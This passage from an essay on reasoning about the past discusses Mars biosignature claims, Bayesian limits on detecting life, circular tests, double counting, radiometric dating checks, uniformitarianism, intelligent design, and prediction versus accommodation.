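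Hurowitz and colleagues call the spots and specks "potential biosignatures" and do not claim to have found life. Under the NASA definition they use, such a feature is consistent with life, but researchers must gather more data before deciding whether life produced it. This caution seems right, because the case against non-biological explanations assumes that the rock was never very hot and that there was no unseen source of sulfide. It also covers only the explanations proposed so far.

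In June 2026 scientists reported more organic matter from the same group of rocks. Thompson (2026), in *NASA Mars rover finds record-breaking trove of organic molecules*, reports that the data confirm the presence of macromolecular carbon, meaning carbon in large molecules. Gohd (2026), in *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?*, reports hundreds of detections in two mudstones, the most robust in the crater so far, and says that the findings strengthen the case for past life. They may do so slightly, but the most plausible non-biological explanation of the reduced iron also requires organic matter, so finding it supports both explanations and does little to favour either.

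Inyama (2026), in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock*, says that only samples returned to Earth can settle whether the carbon came from life or ordinary chemistry. Perseverance has drilled a core from Cheyava Falls, but Reinhard noted in 2025 that the plan to bring its samples back faced logistical and financial difficulties. Laboratories on Earth could learn much more from the core than the rover can, but they might still not settle the matter. Geologists can collect as much rock from Isua as they like, and they still disagree about it. They also disagree about whether life made the similar pale spots in some ancient red rocks on Earth.

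### Measuring how far anyone has looked

Vickers and colleagues argue that astrobiologists move too easily from "there is no known non-biological explanation" to "life is probably the cause". In 1957 the astronomer William Sinton found that certain wavelengths were missing from the light of Mars and judged it "extremely likely" that plants grew there. Other scientists later traced the effect to heavy hydrogen in Earth's atmosphere. In 1996 a NASA team made a subtler argument about the Martian meteorite ALH84001. They admitted that chemistry could explain each of its odd features separately, but thought that life best explained them together. Over the next 25 years, other researchers found non-biological explanations for these features too.

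These cases suggest that it is easy to confuse ruling out the known mimics, meaning processes that produce the same trace without life, with finding out how many mimics there are. Vickers and colleagues think that research on the second task has barely begun in most of astrobiology, so ruling out the known mimics often provides little evidence of life.

They apply this to a seven-step scale that a group including NASA scientists proposed in 2021 for reporting confidence in the detection of life. A claim reaches step four when researchers have shown that all known non-biological sources are implausible in that environment. This should make us very confident if researchers have spent decades looking for such sources, but it should hardly affect our confidence if they started last week. The claim is on step four in both cases.

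Bayes's theorem doesn't avoid the problem, because "there was no life" is a catch-all hypothesis with no definite likelihood. Someone with no idea might set it at 0.5, but Vickers and colleagues object that this number would describe only that person's opinion. Giving a range would be more honest, but if the experts don't know, the range runs from 0 to 1.

Their alternative comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which rates its confidence in a statement by how strong the evidence is and how much experts agree. Under this system, confidence in the Isua claim would have been undefined in 2016, because nobody else had had time to examine it, and low by 2019. It has an advantage over a scale on which every claim must be given a number, because scientists can answer that it's too early to say.

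It is less clear that agreement measures how thoroughly scientists have searched. Vickers and colleagues hope that cautious scientists will disagree with confident ones whenever many mimics might remain undiscovered. But a whole community can overlook the same explanations, as Stanford argued Darwin and his contemporaries did. Vickers and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest that astrobiologists spend more time with historians and philosophers. A record of where people had looked for mimics, and how hard, would be more direct evidence, though Vickers and colleagues doubt that anyone could tell when the list of mimics was halfway complete.

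Their history also consists of failures, which could make the prospects look worse than they are. *The Call for a New Definition of Biosignature*, by Gillen, Jeancolas and colleagues, includes a success. In the twentieth century, some scientists argued that petroleum formed deep in the Earth without life and that the biological molecules in it were contamination. These alternatives failed after thorough examination. Geologists and chemists have since traced each stage by which dead organisms turn into oil, and oil companies have tested that knowledge by drilling.

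Gillen and colleagues define a biosignature as a phenomenon that life is known to be able to explain "and whose potential abiotic causes have been reasonably explored and ruled out" ("abiotic" means without life). If researchers haven't yet done this, the phenomenon is only a potential biosignature. Whether they have done enough depends on how much time and attention they have given the alternatives and how far experts agree. By this definition, petroleum is a biosignature and the structures at Isua are potential biosignatures.

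This definition is a workable compromise between excluding every possible cause and excluding only the ones that come to mind. But the categories aren't always easy to apply. Gillen and colleagues put ALH84001 in neither category, because researchers in 1996 knew of possible non-biological causes that they could not rule out. Under the paper's definition, that seems to make it a potential biosignature. It would be clearer to say that the meteorite was one in 1996 and stopped being one as chemists explained its features. Gillen and colleagues also accept that even a full biosignature might have a cause other than life, and they decline to put a percentage on that risk.

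### Thousands of planets

Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, calculates what happens if astronomers admit that they know nothing about how common mimics are. He imagines a telescope that checks many planets for some signal and never makes a mistake about whether the signal is there. Let f be the fraction of planets on which life produces the signal, and C the probability that something else produces it on any given planet. The signal is absent only if neither does, so the probability of finding it on a planet is

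1 − (1 − f)(1 − C)

Kipping compares the hypothesis that f is zero with the hypothesis that it is greater than zero. Neither gives the results a definite probability until someone assigns priors to f and C. He first uses uniform priors, which treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally probable, and averages over them. If all of N planets show the signal, the evidence favours life by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

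to 1. One planet favours life by 1.5 to 1. The sum then grows very slowly, because a long run of signals also makes it more likely that mimics are nearly universal. A survey of 25 planets, roughly what NASA's proposed Habitable Worlds Observatory might manage, would favour life by only about 3.9 to 1 even if every planet showed the signal. Reaching 10 to 1, which Kipping counts as strong evidence, would take 12,366 planets, all with the signal. Under two other priors that are also meant to express ignorance, it would take about 44 trillion or 67 trillion.

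The required number falls sharply if astronomers can put a limit on how common the mimics are:

| Highest value of C that astronomers allow | Planets needed, if all show the signal |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 83 |
| 0.999 | 461 |
| 0.9999 | 2,165 |
| 1 | 12,366 |

Kipping takes this as a reason not to set a limit, because nobody could justify 0.999 over 0.9999 and the choice makes a large difference. But the table also shows that the requirement depends heavily on extreme values of C. The uniform prior gives only a 1% probability to values above 0.99, yet excluding them cuts the requirement from 12,366 planets to 83. Even if astronomers don't know which mimics exist, they might well be able to argue that no mimic affects more than 99 planets in 100. The gap between 12,366 and 44 trillion is another sign that ignorance about mimics doesn't single out one prior.

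Kipping also suggests a way to keep the uniform priors. Astronomers could divide the planets into two groups in which life is likely to be more common in one than in the other, but mimics are equally common in both. If one group then shows the signal much more often, mimics alone are a poor explanation. With 12 planets in each group, 40 of the 169 possible results would be strong evidence for life. (This doesn't mean that the chance of success is 40 in 169, because the results aren't equally probable.)

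The hard part is choosing the groups, because planets that differ in how well they suit life will usually differ in their chemistry too, and so perhaps in the processes that mimic signs of life. Kipping tentatively proposes comparing Earth-sized planets that have a similar neighbour at a suitable distance from their star with those that don't, since life might spread from one neighbour to the other. He admits there may be too few such pairs close enough to study.

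Allwood's survey at Strelley Pool similarly compared reefs that would have suited stromatolite-building microbes with places that would not. It has the same weakness, because a non-biological process that nobody has thought of might also need calm, shallow water.

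## When a test of the past begs the question

Allwood's comparison between reefs and deeper water would have been worthless if her team had identified the reefs by their stromatolites. The "reefs" would then have been rich in stromatolites no matter where the stromatolites had grown or what had made them. A test is circular in this way if investigators guarantee its result by using the hypothesis, or something that presupposes it.

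People who complain of circular reasoning about the past may mean any of three faults. The simplest is using the hypothesis to interpret the trace that is meant to test it. Suppose a chronicle reports that raiders burned every village in a valley in 1200. An archaeologist finds a burnt layer in each village and dates them all to 1200 because of the chronicle. She can't then cite those dates as evidence that the villages burned in the same year.

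Another fault is inferring an event from a theory and then counting the event as support for the theory. Someone who believes that impacts cause all mass extinctions may conclude that one must have occurred at the end of the Permian, and then list it among the cases that support the theory.

People also use the same trace both to build a hypothesis and to confirm it. An archaeologist notices that a row of stones points to the midsummer sunrise, suggests that the builders aimed it there, and then offers the alignment as proof. This is often a mistake but sometimes harmless.

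Explaining a trace by the event it is evidence for is not circular. Karl Popper thought it suspicious to explain a fact by a theory when that fact is the only evidence for the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reports Bamford's reply that the theory explains the fact but is not evidence for it. For example, glass on the floor may be our only evidence that a ball broke the window. The ball explains the glass, but we can know the glass is there without knowing about the ball.

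### Counting evidence twice

Eighteenth-century chemists explained fire by phlogiston, a substance they thought burning things gave off. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses their theory to show how people count evidence twice. Chemists watched a flame go out in a closed container and then explained that the air had become saturated with phlogiston. They also believed in phlogiston because fire produced heat and light, but once they believed in it, they could easily feel that the theory had predicted the heat and light.

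Yudkowsky's simpler example is a wet pavement. Suppose the probability of rain is 20%, and an unreliable report that the pavement is wet favours rain by 4 to 1 (both numbers are invented). The report raises the probability of rain to 50%. Rain now being more likely makes a wet pavement more likely too, and a wet pavement is evidence of rain. Someone who applied the factor of 4 again for this reason would reach 80%, and a third time would give 94%, even though there was only one report.

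The computer scientist Judea Pearl compares the correct method to how soldiers in a line could count themselves. Each soldier passes back the number in front, passes forward the number behind, and keeps the two counts separate. If they passed on a combined total, they would count some soldiers again. Similarly, a palaeontologist may infer from a dinosaur's teeth that it hunted, and then explain the teeth by the hunting, but the explanation is no reason to become more confident that it hunted.

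Phlogiston theory made a risky prediction, so Yudkowsky is a little unfair when he says it could explain everything. If burning things give off a substance, they should lose weight, but chemists found that some gain weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that some defenders explained this away by saying that phlogiston has negative weight, although chemists knew of nothing else that did and many things get lighter when they burn.

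### A check for circularity

A test is circular if, with the auxiliary assumptions held fixed, including the rules for interpreting the trace, the trace could not have counted against the hypothesis. If the archaeologist's rule is to date burnt layers by the chronicle, she will date every layer to 1200. That result has a probability of 1 whether or not the villages burned together, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the dates favour neither hypothesis. If she instead dates charred beams by their tree rings, she might find that one village burned in 1150, which would count against the chronicle.

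The Permian example fails the check too. It treats every mass extinction as evidence of an impact, so no extinction could count against the theory. A search for iridium and shocked quartz in rocks from the end of the Permian could count against it, because a geologist might find neither.

Some philosophers have used similar reasoning to argue that evidence never supports a hypothesis built to fit it, because the fit was guaranteed. Deborah Mayo replies that "guaranteed" can mean that the hypothesis would have fitted whatever the data had been, or that it would have fitted whether it was true or false. If a teacher averages her students' test scores and claims that the result is their average, the fit is guaranteed only in the first sense, because a false claim about the average can't match a correct calculation. Likewise, someone who counts 212 rings in a stump can use the same rings to propose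 and to support the hypothesis that the tree lived for about 212 years, because the rings could have refuted that figure if the rules for counting were held fixed.

The check also applies when scientists discard evidence. One of three sets of results from the 1919 eclipse appeared to contradict Einstein, and astronomers rejected it on the grounds that the Sun's heat had distorted a mirror. If their only reason for suspecting the mirror had been the disagreement with Einstein, no result could have counted against him. Mayo thinks they had good independent grounds for suspecting it, while the philosopher Robert Hudson thinks there was legitimate reason to doubt the mirror explanation.

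### Using theory to interpret traces

We need some theory to interpret any trace. Kosso argues in *Epistemic Independence Between Textual and Material Evidence* that this is harmless if the theory is independent of the one the evidence is meant to test. He compares historical evidence to evidence in court. If a witness reports hearing two shots and the police find two bullets, the agreement is impressive because the witness could not tamper with the bullets and, ideally, didn't know about them. Agreement between two witnesses is much less impressive if they settled on their story beforehand.

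Kosso warns that texts and artefacts aren't automatically independent. In 449 BC the tribute that the Greek town of Karystos paid to Athens fell from seven and a half talents to five. Such cuts often came after Athenian settlers seized land. Archaeologists also found an orderly group of farms nearby, tentatively dated to the late fifth century, of the sort that settlers might establish all at once. The tribute cut and the farms support each other as evidence of an Athenian settlement. But if the archaeologists had dated the farms by assuming they belonged to the settlers of 449, the agreement in date would not have counted as evidence.

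Archaeologists have long worried that their assumptions shape what they record, so that their data can only confirm what they already think. *How Archaeological Evidence Bites Back* (Wylie 2016) describes a case in which data instead challenged archaeologists' conclusions. In the 1970s, archaeologists used grave goods and burial customs to identify immigrants in a late Roman cemetery at Lankhills, in Winchester, and traced most of them to central Europe. Later researchers measured oxygen and strontium isotopes in the teeth, which depend on the water and food a person consumed. Only about half of the people with local isotopes had local-style burials. Several people who had probably grown up far from Britain also had local-style burials. The isotopes and the burial both pointed to central Europe in only one case.

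Interpreting the isotopes also required a lot of theory, such as maps of how groundwater varies across Europe. But those maps don't depend on what Romans put in their graves, so the isotope results could contradict the earlier interpretation.

Testing is harder when the auxiliary assumptions come from the same general theory as the hypothesis. *Bootstrapping in Un-Natural Sciences* maintains that this happens very often in archaeology. The philosopher Clark Glymour argued that one part of a theory can still help to test another, as long as the evidence could have contradicted the part being tested. This condition is much the same as the check above, and it protects against a guaranteed result but not against a mistake in the shared theory that affects every test in the same way.

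Philosophers who use the history of science as evidence face the same charge. Kyle Stanford's argument that scientists overlook serious alternatives relies on his account of Darwin and other nineteenth-century biologists. If he chose or simplified the episodes to suit his conclusion, they don't support it. Cañas (2024), in *Evidential Reasoning in History and Philosophy of Science*, defends the use of such evidence in general, but accepts Stanford's evidence only if his handling of the history hasn't made it unreliable.

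### Rocks and fossils

Geologists date rocks by their fossils and fossils by their rocks, and creationists often object that this is circular. But geologists first work out the order of the layers without assuming when any fossil species lived. They use superposition, the principle that in undisturbed layers the lower ones are older, because a layer can only settle on one that is already there. Folding sometimes turns layers upside down, but ripples, mud cracks and burrows usually show which way was up.

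In the decades around 1800, the English surveyor William Smith and others found that fossils occur in the same order in one place after another. Geologists could then date an isolated outcrop by a fossil whose place in the sequence they had learned from other rocks. The order could have failed to repeat. It also can't be a product of evolutionary theory, because geologists had established much of it decades before Darwin published.

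Superposition and fossils give an order but not an age in years. For that, geologists mostly use radioactive decay, often in volcanic ash above or below the fossils. The geologist Ian Metcalfe (2004), in *Radio-isotopic Calibration of the Phanerozoic Geological Timescale*, describes this as adding numerical ages to rocks that fossils have already placed in order. A radioactive "parent" isotope decays into a "daughter" at a known rate. If a crystal started with no daughter atoms and nothing has entered or left it since, its age is

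t = (1/λ) × ln(1 + D/P)

where D and P are the amounts of daughter and parent today, and λ is the decay constant, which measures how fast the parent decays. Bokulich, in *Calibration, Coherence, and Consilience in Radiometric Measures of Geologic Time*, explains that geologists call this result a date. They infer an age from it only after considering the crystal's history.

### How a disturbed sample gives itself away

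The assumption that nothing has entered or left is often false, but geologists can test it. Zircon crystals take in uranium as they form and exclude lead. Uranium has two isotopes that decay at different rates into two isotopes of lead, so geologists can date each crystal in two ways. Suppose a crystal is 1,000 million years old and has just lost a fifth of its lead. One method will give an age of about 810 million years and the other about 860 million. The disagreement shows that something has disturbed the crystal.

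Many minerals contain some of the daughter isotope from the start. The isochron method deals with this by comparing several minerals from one rock. Rubidium-87 decays into strontium-87, while the amount of strontium-86 doesn't change, so for an undisturbed mineral

(⁸⁷Sr/⁸⁶Sr now) = (⁸⁷Sr/⁸⁶Sr at the start) + (⁸⁷Rb/⁸⁶Sr now) × (e^(λt) − 1)

Minerals that crystallise from the same well-mixed melt start with the same strontium ratio, because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions. But the minerals take in different amounts of rubidium. If nothing disturbs them, they fall on a straight line, called an isochron, when their strontium ratios are plotted against their rubidium ratios. The line's slope gives the age, and the point where it meets the vertical axis gives the starting strontium ratio.

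Here are some invented measurements for a rock that is a billion years old and began with a strontium ratio of 0.704:

| Mineral | ⁸⁷Rb/⁸⁶Sr | ⁸⁷Sr/⁸⁶Sr if undisturbed | ⁸⁷Sr/⁸⁶Sr if water has altered mineral C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.711 |
| B | 2 | 0.732 | 0.732 |
| C | 5 | 0.774 | 0.760 |

In the last column, no straight line passes through all three points, so the geologist has reason not to trust the date. Two points always lie on a line, so she needs at least three minerals, and preferably more. The test isn't circular, even though the same theory of decay applies to every mineral, because mineral C could have missed the line through A and B.

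A straight line doesn't prove that the date is right. If heat resets every mineral completely, the line gives the time of the heating. Mixing two different materials can also produce a straight line, and then the slope may not correspond to any real age.

### What the dates still depend on

Separate dating methods can also give different dates for the same event. In the 1990s, researchers dated the end-Permian extinction to 250.0 million years ago by the argon method, which relies on the decay of potassium, and to 251.4 million by the uranium-lead method. The gap was several times the stated errors. Bokulich argues that such discrepancies are valuable because they show where a method is going wrong. This one led geologists to revise the decay constant of potassium.

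The argon method also requires a standard, a mineral of known age that a laboratory tests alongside the sample. A common standard comes from an eruption in Colorado about 28 million years ago. Researchers recalibrated it against volcanic ash in Moroccan sediments, which they had dated by matching the layers to regular changes in the Earth's orbit. Largely because of this recalibration, a quarter of the boundaries in the official geological time scale moved in 2012, almost half of them by more than 4 million years. The dates of about 65 million years for the Chicxulub crater come from older measurements, and geologists now put the impact at about 66 million.

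The Moroccan layers have now helped set the argon standard, so their agreement with argon dates is no longer an independent check. Geologists could have gone further and tied the argon method directly to the uranium one, but they chose not to, partly so that each could still test the other. According to *Current and Future Radioisotopic Calibration of the Geological Time Scale*, the 2012 scale isn't necessarily more accurate for periods that had no new dates.

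Fossils can also make a particular test circular. Suppose a geologist marks the end of the Cretaceous in each cliff at the last ammonite, and reports that ammonites died out everywhere at the end of the Cretaceous. Her choice of marker guaranteed that result. She could avoid this by marking the boundary with the iridium layer, since the last ammonite could then lie above it or well below it. Most sedimentary rocks contain nothing suitable for radiometric dating, so geologists who study when a species lived must watch for this problem.

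### Whether the present is the key to the past

Radiometric dating assumes that decay rates were the same in the past. Critics charge more broadly that geologists assume past processes were like present ones, so that no trace could show otherwise. Some nineteenth-century geologists came close to deserving this criticism. Charles Lyell, the best-known defender of "uniformitarianism", held that the causes at work today had always acted with about the same intensity.

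Geologists now usually defend a weaker principle called actualism. They start from processes they can observe, but don't assume those processes have always operated at the same rate or under the same conditions. The philosopher Meghan Page argues that geologists often use reconstructions of the past to test how stable present-day processes are. On her account, we use the present to interpret the past, but we can also learn from the past that a process we see today hasn't always worked the same way.

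Radiocarbon dating, which Bokulich discusses, is a good example. Its users first assumed that the air had always contained the same proportion of radioactive carbon. Researchers could test this with tree rings by counting the years and measuring the carbon in each ring. The ring counts and radiocarbon dates didn't match, so scientists gave up the assumption. They now correct radiocarbon dates with a curve based on tree rings for roughly the last 14,000 years and mainly on leaves from the yearly layers of a Japanese lake before that. The lake record at first had counting errors and gaps between sections of core, so researchers drilled new cores to fix it.

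Fossil corals provide a test over a much longer period. Tides slow the Earth's rotation, and astronomers once estimated that this lengthens the day by about two thousandths of a second per century. If that rate had held for the past 380 million years, the day would have been about 2.1 hours shorter at the start of that period, and a year would have had about 400 days. In 1963 the palaeontologist John Wells counted the fine growth lines on corals of roughly that age and found about 400 per year, compared with about 360 on living corals.

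This test assumes that corals add one line a day, and the lines are hard to count. But even under that assumption, Wells could have found 365 lines per year of growth, the number we would expect if the corals were only a few thousand years old. His result therefore supports the radiometric age as well as the slowing of the Earth. It doesn't show that the Earth slowed at a constant rate, and later evidence indicates that the rate varied.

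Decay rates are harder to test so far back, but physicists have some evidence. About two billion years ago, a uranium deposit at Oklo, in Gabon, became a natural nuclear reactor. The mixture of isotopes it left is close to what present-day nuclear physics predicts, which limits how much the relevant forces can have changed.

Geologists have sometimes held on to uniformity too firmly. In the 1920s J Harlen Bretz proposed that an enormous flood had carved the channels of eastern Washington State. Many colleagues resisted for decades, partly because the proposal seemed to revive the catastrophic explanations that geologists had abandoned. If a geologist insisted on explaining every canyon by slow erosion, no canyon could count as evidence of a flood. Geologists eventually accepted the floods because of traces such as giant ripple marks, which slow erosion doesn't produce.

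Page's argument shows that geologists can test particular regularities by relying on others that they have no special reason to doubt, although nobody can test them all at once. Doubt about all of them together applies equally to last week's experiments, so it is not a criticism of geology in particular.

### The designer's aims

The check also explains what is wrong with a common defence of intelligent design. Suppose someone claims that a designer made the human eye, and infers the designer's aims from the eye itself. If the eye had been different, the same person would have inferred different aims. Because no feature of the eye could have counted against the hypothesis, none is evidence for it.

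Behe says we can be as confident that an intelligent agent designed certain biological systems as we are that one designed mousetraps or Mount Rushmore. Sober replies that mousetraps are different because we already know, independently of the mousetrap in front of us, what people want and what they can make.

A defender could infer the designer's aims from one organ and test them on another. Octopus eyes have no blind spot, which might suggest a designer who wanted uninterrupted vision. Human eyes do have one, because the optic nerve passes through the retina, so they would count against that hypothesis. This is a real test, as long as the defender doesn't then decide that the designer wanted something else for humans. But even if the hypothesis passed, the aims would lack the independent support Sober asks for, because the octopus eye is evidence of what a designer wanted only if a designer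 made it.

### Evidence that people already knew

The Alvarezes proposed the impact hypothesis because they had already found the iridium. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence that prompted a hypothesis can support it as strongly as a successful prediction can. Predictivists say it can't. William Whewell thought that a theory which correctly predicts something surprising can't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and should mean little to scientists. John Maynard Keynes suggested that someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has other reasons for it, and that people mistake the support from those reasons for support from the prediction.

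The philosopher Patrick Maher defended predictivism with a thought experiment. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down 100 results in advance, ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both have now given the same sequence, but almost everyone would trust the second person more about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹, so even if we suppose that only one person in a million can reliably predict coin tosses, the second person almost certainly can.

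Marc Lange changed the example so that the tosses alternate perfectly between heads and tails. In this version, we trust both people about equally. He concludes that prediction matters in Maher's case because it suggests that some hidden pattern connects the tosses, which we don't need it to do when we can already see the pattern. *Prediction and accommodation revisited* similarly argues that Maher has found no scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence matters.

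John Worrall's alternative is to ask what the evidence was needed for. A general theory often leaves some quantity unspecified, and scientists use data to work out its value. In his example, physicists calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the bright and dark bands it makes after passing through two slits. The bands support a particular wavelength on the assumption that light is a wave, but they don't support the assumption itself. If physicists then use that wavelength to correctly predict the result of a different experiment, that result supports the wave theory.

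Worrall's distinction works well for the impact. The estimate of the meteorite's size came from the amount of iridium, so the fit between the two is no extra evidence. The excess of iridium still favours an impact over disease, and the width of the crater was a real test of the estimated size. The distinction also applies to the designer. We may be able to infer from the eye what a designer wanted, if there was one, but the eye doesn't support the claim that there was one.

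Most of these accounts treat the timing as a clue to something else, such as whether someone adjusted the hypothesis or gave it so many adjustable parts that it matched random errors in the data. If we can examine how the hypothesis was built, we can look for those faults directly. The philosopher Roger White thinks prediction would keep some value even then, because we are never completely sure how reliable our methods are, and successful predictions are evidence that they work. This seems right, but the advantage is modest, and evidence that was already known can still be very strong.

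Bayesians have a further difficulty with such evidence. If we already know that E is true, its probability is 1, and so is its probability given H. Bayes's theorem then gives

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E) = P(H)

so E can't make H any more probable. Glymour raised this problem of old evidence in 1980. Astronomers had known about the shift in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years before general relativity explained it, and physicists rightly took it as strong support.

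Colin Howson's answer is to use the probabilities we would have if we didn't know E. Daniel Garber proposed instead that Einstein learned something new in 1915, which was that his theory implied the shift. That may describe how Einstein's confidence changed, but it doesn't explain why the shift is still evidence for physicists who learned of the connection years ago. Howson's answer does, although it can be hard to say what we would believe if we had never known some familiar fact.

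For many traces this isn't a serious obstacle. A geologist can use the composition of meteorites and the way dust spreads to estimate how probable an iridium layer is after an impact, without using the measurements from the clay. Such an estimate is much harder to make for a fact that has shaped nearly everything else we believe. Darwin wanted to explain why offspring resemble their parents, and nobody can say with confidence what a biologist who had never noticed the resemblance would have expected.
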